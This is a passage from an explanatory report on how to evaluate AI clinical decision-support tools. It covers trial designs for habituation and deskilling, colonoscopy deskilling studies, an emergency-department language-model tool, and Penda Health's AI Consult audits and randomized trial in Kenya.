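| Habituation | *Δ*ₜ = *Y*ₜ(1,1) − *Y*ₜ(0,1) | Being used to the tool, while still having it | −4 points |
| Skilling | *λ*ₜ = *Y*ₜ(1,0) − *Y*ₜ(0,0) | Losing the tool after long use, compared with never having had it | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because *Y*ₜ(0,1) cancels when they are added. In this example, the global effect is 10 − 4 = 6.

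A hospital deciding whether to adopt the tool permanently mainly needs the global effect. But if it knows only that the tool adds 6 points, it won't realize that the tool used to add 10. Retraining or showing the advice only for the cases where it helps most might recover some of the loss. The opposite pattern, early harm followed by improvement, would suggest that clinicians need practice with the tool before they use it on patients, or that its screen is hard to understand.

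The same habituation effect can have different causes. Clinicians may have stopped checking the advice, so that they accept more of the AI's errors than they used to, or they may have stopped paying attention to it, so that they miss more of its good suggestions. Either change can produce a 4-point loss, but a reminder to be sceptical would help with the first and worsen the second. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing clinicians to find out which is happening.

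The skilling effect matters when the system is down, the hospital drops the tool, or a clinician moves to a job without it. A negative value means clinicians have lost skill ("deskilling"). The effect can also be positive if they learned something from the tool that they still remember without it.

A tool's benefit can also change for reasons other than habit. Suppose it adds 10 points in the first week of a trial and 6 points half a year later. Clinicians may have got used to it, or the patients may have changed so that even a new user would now gain only 6 points. To tell which, researchers need some clinicians who start using the tool half a year into the trial. If they gain 10 points, habituation explains the whole decline.

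### Randomizing patient by patient

The simplest way to run a trial is to have the software randomly show or hide its advice for each patient. Every clinician then treats patients in both arms, so differences in ability between clinicians largely cancel out, and the trial needs relatively few patients. The drawback is that clinicians carry habits they formed with the tool over to the patients they treat without it.

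Suppose a hospital runs such a trial among clinicians who have used the tool for a long time. In the example, they are right 76% of the time with it and 66% without it, so the trial reports a gain of 10 points. Yet adopting the tool raised their accuracy by only 6 points, from 70% to 76%. The other 4 points are skill that the control patients' doctors lost by using it. (The 10 points match the immediate effect only by coincidence.)

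In symbols, the trial estimates *τ*ₜ − *λ*ₜ when it should estimate *τ*ₜ. If clinicians had learned from the tool and were right 74% of the time without it, the same trial would measure a gain of only 2 points. The treatment has affected the control group, a problem statisticians call contamination.

These figures assume that clinicians keep their old habits during the trial, although they now get advice for only some patients. Clinicians who are new to the tool and get advice for half their patients form only part of the habit they would form in full use. Wang and Baiocchi calculated the resulting bias for three simplified patterns of behaviour, assuming that unassisted skill does not change.

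Suppose an AI is right on 75% of yes-or-no decisions, and a long trial shows its advice for half of them. If full use would eventually make clinicians 20 points more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right, the trial underestimates the global effect by 5 points. Automation bias makes the tool more beneficial in this model because clinicians who defer to an AI that is usually right become more accurate. If clinicians instead learn to agree 20 points more often when the AI is right and 20 points less often when it is wrong, the trial underestimates the effect by 10 points.

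Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. Clinicians who see half as many alerts tire of them less, so the tool looks better in the trial than it would in full use. In these models the bias does not shrink as the trial adds clinicians, so a very large trial can give a precise but wrong answer.

### Randomizing clinicians or sites

Researchers can avoid these problems by assigning each clinician to have the tool for all her patients or for none. In the example, they would compare 76% with 70% and correctly find a gain of 6 points. To learn how the gain changed with use, they would also need to analyse the results by the time since each clinician received the tool.

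Clinicians can still affect one another. A doctor with the tool may pass on what she has learned to a colleague without it, or discourage him from using it. If the tool leads her to order more laboratory tests or send more patients to intensive care, his patients may wait longer for these services. Some patients also see several clinicians, who may be in different arms. When such influence is strong, researchers can randomize whole sites, such as clinics or hospitals. This is a form of cluster randomization, which assigns everyone in a group to the same arm. Assigning all of one clinician's patients together is another form. The randomized trial of AI Consult also used clusters.

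The price is a larger trial. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional one provides less new information than a patient of someone else would. If every cluster has *m* patients, the trial needs more patients than an unclustered one by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *ρ* is the intracluster correlation, the share of variation in the outcome that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if clinicians are interchangeable and 1 if all patients of the same clinician have the same result.

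Suppose 40 clinicians each treat 100 patients and *ρ* is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 672 independent ones. Doubling the number of clinicians raises this effective sample size to 1,345, whereas doubling the number of patients per clinician raises it only to 731.

To detect the gain from 70% to 76%, a trial needs about 1,710 independent patients across both arms. With 100 patients per clinician, it needs about 102 clinicians and 10,200 patients. Forty clinicians would be too few no matter how many patients each one saw, because their patients would be equivalent to at most 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800 independent patients.

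Randomizing sites usually makes this worse because there are fewer of them. If the same 4,000 patients attended ten clinics and *ρ* were 0.02, they would provide about as much information as 445 independent patients. With five clinics in each arm, one unusually good clinic could also produce a misleading result.

### Starting and stopping at different times

In a stepped wedge trial, every site begins without the tool and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. This suits a hospital group that plans to introduce the tool everywhere but cannot do so at once. At each step, researchers can measure the immediate effect by comparing sites that have just started with sites still waiting. They can also compare longer-term users with new ones to measure the habituation effect for that length of use.

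However, more sites have the tool later in the trial than earlier, so any other improvement over that period can look like a benefit of the tool unless the analysis accounts for it. By the end, no site without the tool is left for comparison. The trial also can't measure the skilling effect, because nobody gives the tool up.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to fill these gaps. Some clinicians always have the tool, some never do, some start using it partway through, and some stop. The table shows the simplest version, with a single change after six months. The share of clinicians in each group comes from their formula, which aims to minimize the worst-case combined error in all four estimates.

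| Group | Share of clinicians | First six months | After six months | Correct decisions just after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31% | No tool | No tool | 70% |
| Always | 25% | Tool | Tool | 76% |
| Starts | 25% | No tool | Tool | 80% |
| Stops | 18% | Tool | No tool | 66% |

Comparing each of the other three groups with the "never" group gives the global effect (+6), the immediate effect (+10) and the skilling effect (−4). Comparing "always" with "starts" gives the habituation effect (−4). All four groups work during the same weeks, so a change in the season or in the patients would affect them equally.

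After the change, only the "always" and "never" groups, 57% of the clinicians, contribute to the estimate of the global effect, whereas all clinicians would contribute in an ordinary trial that randomized them. Trials with more start and stop dates have fewer clinicians on each schedule, and a trial with five periods needs at least ten schedules. The record system also has to track where each clinician is in her schedule.

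The double wedge therefore suits large trials. Wang and Baiocchi simulated clinicians who increasingly deferred to an AI and compared the typical error of each design's estimate of the global effect. The double wedge was more accurate than patient-by-patient randomization only with more than about 175 clinicians if past use influenced them strongly, 833 if it influenced them moderately, and 3,678 if it influenced them weakly. The median trial in their literature review had 89 clinicians. In a trial of that size, patient-by-patient randomization could easily be more accurate despite its bias, at least if clinicians' unassisted skill does not change, as the simulations assumed. But it would not separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects.

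| What researchers randomize | Result in the example | Main source of bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients of experienced users | +10 | Clinicians' habits affect the control patients | Few extra patients, but no estimate of lost skill |
| Clinicians | +6 | Colleagues influence one another | More patients, because of clustering |
| Sites | +6 | Chance differences when there are few sites | Usually the most patients |
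| Start dates (stepped wedge) | +10 for new users, falling to +6 | Other changes during the trial | No unassisted group at the end |
| Start and stop dates (stepped double wedge) | +6, +10, −4 and −4 | Colleagues influence one another | Many clinicians and a complicated schedule |

For most hospitals, randomizing clinicians is a sensible default, but randomizing sites is better if clinicians work closely together. The double wedge is worth using when a pilot study gives reason to expect habits to change and hundreds of clinicians are available.

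Few researchers have looked for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials, from papers dated January 2023 to June 2026, in which people made decisions with and without an algorithm's help. Just over half were in medicine. In every trial at least one person used the algorithm repeatedly, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with use or persisted after the algorithm was removed. Researchers randomized decision-makers in 189 trials, single decisions in 52 and groups of decision-makers in 11.

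The count of 51 is approximate. An AI tool searched for and screened the papers, and the one human reviewer corrected its answer about repeated exposure for 36 trials. Three-quarters of the trials also took place in a laboratory or used written cases, where people may not use a tool long enough to form habits.

### Comparing the clinician, the AI and the pair

Patient-by-patient randomization has drawbacks, but it can help determine whether a clinician with AI does better than either alone. This is hard to determine in live care because once a doctor treats a patient, nobody sees what would have happened without treatment.

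Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a partial way around this, building on work by Imai and colleagues (2023). They call a decision correct if it gives treatment to those who would do badly without it and withholds it from those who would do well. Suppose a trial randomly shows or hides the AI's advice, with these results:

| Per 1,000 patients | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
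|---|---|---|
| Not treated, and deteriorated | 60 | 40 |
| Not treated, and stayed well | 540 | 580 |
| Treated | 400 | 380 |

Per 1,000 patients, doctors with the advice missed 20 fewer who needed treatment and correctly left 40 more untreated. Randomization makes the two groups alike, so about the same number in each would have stayed well without treatment. Doctors with the advice must therefore have given about 40 fewer unnecessary treatments. In total, the advice prevented about 60 errors, although nobody knows how many of the treated patients needed treatment.

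The method gives only a range for the AI alone, because the AI might have left untreated some patients whom the doctors treated, and those patients' outcomes without treatment are unknown. The range can still be narrow enough to show whether the AI would do better or worse than the doctors.

The team applied the method to a trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release people after their arrest or require a cash deposit first. For randomly chosen cases, the judge saw a recommendation from a formula based on age and criminal history. The judge's decisions agreed with the formula in 69.9% of cases without the recommendation and 75.5% of cases with it. The advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

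Following the formula more often would probably not have helped, because the formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly by requiring deposits from people who would not have caused trouble. So the null result probably can't be explained just by the judge changing too few decisions. A simple formula for bail decisions is weak evidence about whether a modern medical AI would do better than doctors, but the same method would work in a hospital that ran its AI on the control patients without showing clinicians the output.

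It requires that the advice affect patients only through the doctor's decision. This fails if, for example, a doctor tells a patient that the computer considers him at high risk and he changes his behaviour regardless of what she decides. It also ignores the effects of repeated use. Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing the formula's advice in one case affected the judge's later decisions. They found no sign that it did, but acknowledged that their test might have missed a real effect.

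### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of a negative skilling effect comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI detection software at the end of 2021. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after (reviewed in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

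After the introduction, the centres randomly assigned examinations to take place with or without AI. With AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, according to Scimex's *AI assistance for colonoscopies linked to health professionals' skill loss*. The conclusion therefore depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Detection rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| With AI and without it, after its introduction | 25.3% and 22.4% | About +3 points |
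| With AI, and before its introduction | 25.3% and 28.4% | About −3 points |
| Without AI, after and before its introduction | 22.4% and 28.4% | −6 points |

A trial covering only the period after AI was introduced would suggest that it helped, while the comparison with earlier practice suggests that the centres did better before they had it. Neither three-point difference is statistically significant by itself. But this is the pattern that a loss of skill would produce, and it is more extreme than in the worked example, where the tool still helped overall.

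Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, suggests that the same thing may have happened in earlier trials. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. If earlier AI use had already lowered the unassisted detection rate of the doctors in all those trials by six percentage points, the true benefit would be about two points rather than eight. This is an extreme assumption, since many of the doctors may never have used AI before. Zhou points out that one would have to check each trial's design.

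AI may not have caused the drop in Poland. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat. Zhou notes that the paper does not make clear whether all of the later examinations without AI were part of the random assignment. The paper also does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill within three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

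The fall in the detection rate may also be due to chance. Each doctor performed fewer than 100 of the examinations on average, and the gastroenterologist Rajiv Bhuta told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate could vary by 8 percentage points or more in a sample that small. Such variation makes it hard to judge individual doctors, but it is a weaker explanation for the overall result, since the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. It is also unclear how much the fall harmed patients, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matter more for cancer, did not change.

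In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may redirect their attention when software takes over part of a task. They might watch the screen less closely for growths but take more care to expose every fold of the bowel. That shift could be beneficial while the software is on but harmful when it is off. They recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice without it. Budzyń, Mori and Marcin Romańczyk replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

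Two other studies did not find a loss. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
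|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. The experienced doctors are the closest match to those in Poland. After the AI was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a loss of around five percentage points is still possible. The study also had no group that never used AI. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

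In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found that their performance in examinations without AI did not decline. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). The research team included developers of the AI system.

The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, general loss of skill less likely, but they do not rule out a loss among the Polish doctors. The studies used different measures of detection, and the Polish and Norwegian centres used different software. None of the three studies randomly assigned some doctors to use AI and others to work without it over the same months, so they cannot separate the skilling effect from the effects of other changes.

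### Falling use in an emergency department

Advice can also fail because clinicians stop looking at it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a decision support system that combines several large language models. One unit of a busy emergency department had the system and a parallel unit did not. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

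Over the four weeks, doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30%. Use also fell within shifts, where the odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28% with each additional hour at work. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% four hours later.

The decline in use over four weeks could be a form of habituation if it reduced the system's benefit. The decline within a shift is different if use recovers the next day, and a study that recorded only weekly averages would miss it. Alert fatigue in the usual sense may not describe either decline, because doctors had to open the system themselves. Yesil blames exhaustion, but doctors may also have had more patients waiting later in a shift, or more whose diagnosis was already clear. The odds of doctors using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations,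 so they seem to have been choosing where it was worth the effort.

The result for length of stay is hard to interpret. The study had 1,138 patients but only one unit in each arm, so any other difference between the units could have hidden a real benefit or made it look as if there was one. Low use would also have diluted any benefit. If the system saved 30 minutes whenever a doctor used it, but doctors used it for only 30% of patients, the average stay would fall by nine minutes.

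Comparing all patients in the unit that had the system with all patients in the unit that did not measures the effect of making the system available. This is also the effect a hospital gets when it buys one. Comparing only the patients for whom doctors used the system with those for whom they didn't could mislead, because doctors chose when to use it and the two groups probably differed from the start.

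## One tool followed from first audit to randomized trial

Penda Health and its partners tested AI Consult at almost every stage from a small internal audit to a randomized trial. Their results, which cover two versions of the tool, show how the evidence on decision support can change as the tests become more demanding.

| Dates | Study | Visits | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Penda's audit of version 1 | 100 | No harmful advice |
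| July to September 2024 | Physicians' review of version 1 | 1,469 | Harmful advice in 7.8% of visits |
| January to April 2025 | Clinicians with and without version 2 | 39,849 | Fewer errors in the notes, no clear difference for patients |
| April to July 2025 | Randomized trial of version 2 | 9,347 | Better notes, no clear difference for patients |

### Version 1 and the audit of 100 cases

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. A clinician who wanted advice clicked a button in the medical record and chose what kind, such as a short summary or a management plan. GPT-4o then generated comments on the notes typed so far.

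Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases, scoring each reply from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Korom and colleagues report that 64 replies scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, and that one case had too few notes to judge. The team found no unsafe replies.

A sample of 99 can't rule out harmful advice in about 3% of visits, and a larger review found a higher rate. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The panel judged that 99% of the replies agreed with local guidelines. But 115 replies (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, most often an unsuitable medicine, and 37 of them raised major safety concerns. Follow-up records showed no resulting harm to patients.

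Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the audit and the review. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, a sample of 99 would contain no harmful replies only about once in 3,000 tries. More likely, the two groups applied different standards. Penda's staff gave each reply one overall score, while the panel answered a separate question about harm and counted omissions, such as not mentioning a serious possible diagnosis. If only the major concerns are counted, a sample of 99 would contain none about 8% of the time. The panel's judgements were also open to dispute. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a later check found that many of the 37 were matters of opinion.

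Clinicians fully or partly followed 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%). When their own first notes put a patient at risk, the tool's advice led them to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of 547 cases (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. This comparison may be unfair to the clinicians. In most of the major cases, the tool had overlooked or endorsed a mistake already in the notes rather than suggesting a new one, so a clinician who changed nothing could count as having followed harmful advice.

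Penda did not have these results when it moved to version 2. It advertised for the reviewers on 30 January 2025, the same day it began giving the new version to clinicians. It was confident the tool was safe because of the audit of 100 cases, its own testing, and the clinicians' freedom to reject the advice.

### From a button to automatic alerts

Another, simpler problem with version 1 was that clinicians often didn't use it. Korom and colleagues put its uptake at about 60% of visits. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found lower use in the system logs, rising from 4% to 47% of visits between February and the end of September 2024. Korom and colleagues don't date their figure, so it may reflect a further rise after September.

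In interviews, some clinicians said they asked the tool for advice only when a case seemed complex or unclear. This is a weakness of any tool that gives advice only on request, because a clinician who is confident but wrong sees no reason to ask. Clinicians also complained that the tool suggested medicines unavailable in Kenya and misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Obong'o and colleagues recommended looking for alternatives to a tool that clinicians have to consult.

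Version 2 checks the notes automatically and responds with a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. It runs each time a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications. The clinician has to acknowledge only the red pop-up.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early build, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of whatever the clinician was still typing, which could produce another red alert. The first design had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

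Penda also had to decide what should trigger a red alert. It included missing vital signs because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history had triggered so many alerts that Penda relaxed the standard for them, even though the missing details were reasonable to ask about.

### The 2025 study with OpenAI

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. After some staff left, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For the 49, it ran in shadow mode, so the researchers could count the alerts these clinicians would have seen.

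Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the notes still produced a red alert. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were mostly good, so clinicians were not acting on useful advice. Penda fixed the slow responses, arranged coaching by colleagues, praised clinicians who used the tool well, and told each clinician with the tool how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other.

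To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool or that it existed. The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the relative reductions and numbers needed to treat that Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
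|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

In the first month, before the coaching, diagnostic errors were 6% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. The headline reductions of 16% and 13% therefore measure the combined effect of the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to use it. The clinicians without the tool did not get personal feedback on their alerts, and some coaching on common mistakes might have helped them even without AI.

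The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one, so it doesn't undermine the finding that errors fell. But it makes the error rates uncertain, as well as the projection that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 Penda visits a year.

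Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of learning. It would be a positive skilling effect if the clinicians kept the improvement after losing the tool, but the study did not test that. They may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. The two explanations overlap, since measuring the patient's vital signs is one way to avoid an alert.

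Patients reported no clear benefit. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, and about 39% answered. Of these, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (*p* = 0.23). Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of quality. Those who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted a prescription and got one. By that measure, a tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could appear to make care worse.

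Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The hidden version had produced several red alerts. An infant with low oxygen died in the group with the tool. The tool had recommended oxygen, but this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always display properly. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. They found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

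Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, recalls in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* that *Time* magazine covered the study and that many people in global development saw it as a turning point. Okumu warned against celebrating too early. By then, the randomized trial had finished, but its results were not yet out.

### The randomized trial

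The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, and enrolled patients until 16 July. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* in *Nature Medicine* on 26 June 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. They randomized clinicians rather than patients to avoid contamination between the arms.

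The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which arm each patient was in. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event, also without knowing the arm. The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

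Of 9,691 enrolled patients, 9,347 entered the main analysis.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
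| Comprehensive notes | | | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |

An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome with the tool divided by the odds without it. A ratio below 1 favours the tool for failures, hospitalizations and deaths, while a ratio above 1 favours it for ratings of the notes. The tool clearly improved the notes, but the trial did not establish an effect on patients' health. Patients in both arms were equally satisfied, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in each. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool took about three minutes longer than those without it.

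Many of the 51 clinicians in the control arm had probably used version 2 of the tool a few weeks earlier, since Penda employed only a little over 100 clinical officers. Version 1 had also been open to all staff in 2024. If the control clinicians still remembered what they had learned from the tool, the trial would underestimate its benefit to clinicians who had never used it. Conversations between colleagues at the same clinic could also have lowered the estimate, as could a settings error that briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool.

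### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

A slightly larger share of patients had a treatment failure with AI Consult than without it, giving a raw odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. This can happen when the two arms have different mixes of clinics. At Penda's Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 of the trial's patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it.

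Suppose there were only two clinics, and that clinic A had more failures than clinic B whether or not its clinicians used AI:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 21 of 700 (3.0%) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 300 (0.7%) | 7 of 700 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 23 of 1,000 (2.3%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate at each clinic but appears to raise it overall, because most of the patients whose clinicians had the tool attended the clinic where failures were common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's model reduces the problem by allowing each clinic and clinician to have a different underlying failure rate.

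The adjusted ratio is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a model fitted to only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician. The main tables don't break the failures down by clinic and arm, so readers can't check how much of the shift the mix of clinics explains. In a separate analysis, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are not 14 independent results.

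On 23 July 2026, the US radio network NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures such as death or unresolved symptoms" in a story that Michigan Public republished. The 23% is the reduction in the adjusted odds of failure, calculated by subtracting the odds ratio of 0.77 from 1, although the actual number of failures was higher in the arm with the tool. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The story says the decrease was not statistically significant but attributes this to the small number of failures, so a reader could easily conclude that the benefit was real but unproven. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

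### How many patients a trial would need

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Few treatments halve the failure rate in primary care, where many patients would recover anyway. With the researchers' own allowance for clustering, a trial of this size would have only about a 27% chance of a statistically significant result if the tool really reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit but only weak evidence against a modest one.

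Bilal Mateen, a senior author and the chief AI officer at PATH, told the reporter that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The story presents this number straight after his remark that treatment failures are too rare. But in the trial paper, the estimate of more than 100,000 patients refers to rarer events, such as hospitalization and death. Rough calculations for an 80% chance of detecting a 23% reduction in the odds support that reading:

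| Outcome | Rate without the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | About 40,000, allowing for clustering |
| Hospitalization or death | 0.37% | About 144,000, before allowing for clustering |

A trial of 40,000 patients would be expensive because researchers would have to get consent from every patient and phone each one twice. But the 2025 study covered about that many visits in 11 weeks, so a larger trial of treatment failure is possible. The team considered extending its own trial to look for an effect on serious events but decided against it because of the cost and logistics.

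Some problems would remain even with more patients. Fourteen days is too short to see most of the benefit of diagnosing a condition like high blood pressure. Penda's clinics also regularly audit and coach their staff, which leaves less room for improvement than at a typical Kenyan clinic. But a clinic with fewer medicines and tests might be less able to act on the advice.

### Visits that the analysis left out

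The trial paper is inconsistent about patients who saw clinicians from both arms. According to the methods section, the main analysis kept them, but the flow chart shows that the researchers removed 306 such visits before counting the patients in each arm. They also left out 254 visits in which a patient saw several clinicians from the same arm, although these patients' arm was clear.

Patients saw more than one clinician for reasons such as shift changes and follow-up reviews, and some of them may have been sicker than average or harder to diagnose. Although the 560 visits are few compared with the 9,347 in the analysis, they could have changed the result because the trial had only 196 treatment failures. If 5% of the 560 visits had ended in treatment failure, there would have been 28 more, and the result could have moved either way depending on how they divided between the arms. The researchers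 also lost touch with 61 patients in the arm with the tool and 29 in the other.

A stricter analysis would keep each of these patients in the arm of the first clinician they saw. This would make the arms a little more alike, because some patients would have had both kinds of care, but it would avoid dropping patients for something that happened after their visit began.

### Better notes and better care

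The clearest evidence of benefit in both studies comes from physicians who rated the notes without meeting the patients. AI Consult comments on those notes. In the trial, clinicians could copy parts of its suggestions into the record. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end, versus 490). A clinician who asked the same questions and prescribed the same drugs as before, but recorded them more fully, would get a better rating for the same care. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, but text copied from it might have given them a clue.

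In the 2025 study, ratings of the notes by OpenAI's models showed a larger reduction in treatment errors (19–22%) than the physicians' ratings did (13%). Korom and colleagues suggest this could be because clinicians had been adjusting their notes to satisfy a language model.

Better notes can still be useful, for instance to the next clinician who sees the patient. And some changes are hard to put down to writing style, such as the fall in inappropriate medications that the physicians reported in 2025. The trial also measured several specific decisions, and most of these showed no clear change:

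| Measure | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever of at least 38 °C who got antibiotics | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Young children assessed and diagnosed with malnutrition | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |
| Patients classed as at risk of diabetes | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) |

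Only the difference in diabetes risk was statistically significant, and it went in an unexpected direction. The researchers suggest that the tool had identified some of these patients as already having diabetes. The groups with fever and malnutrition were too small to rule out useful improvements. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. But this analysis was not part of the original plan, and the 4 cents does not include the cost of building and maintaining the system.

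Studies can avoid relying on notes by having a second clinician examine the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a study at two Nigerian clinics in which health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after advice from a language model. Physicians who saw and treated the same patients compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests provided a further check. This takes far more work than rating notes, but a physician who examines the patient can notice a symptom that nobody wrote down.

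### What clinicians did with the red alerts

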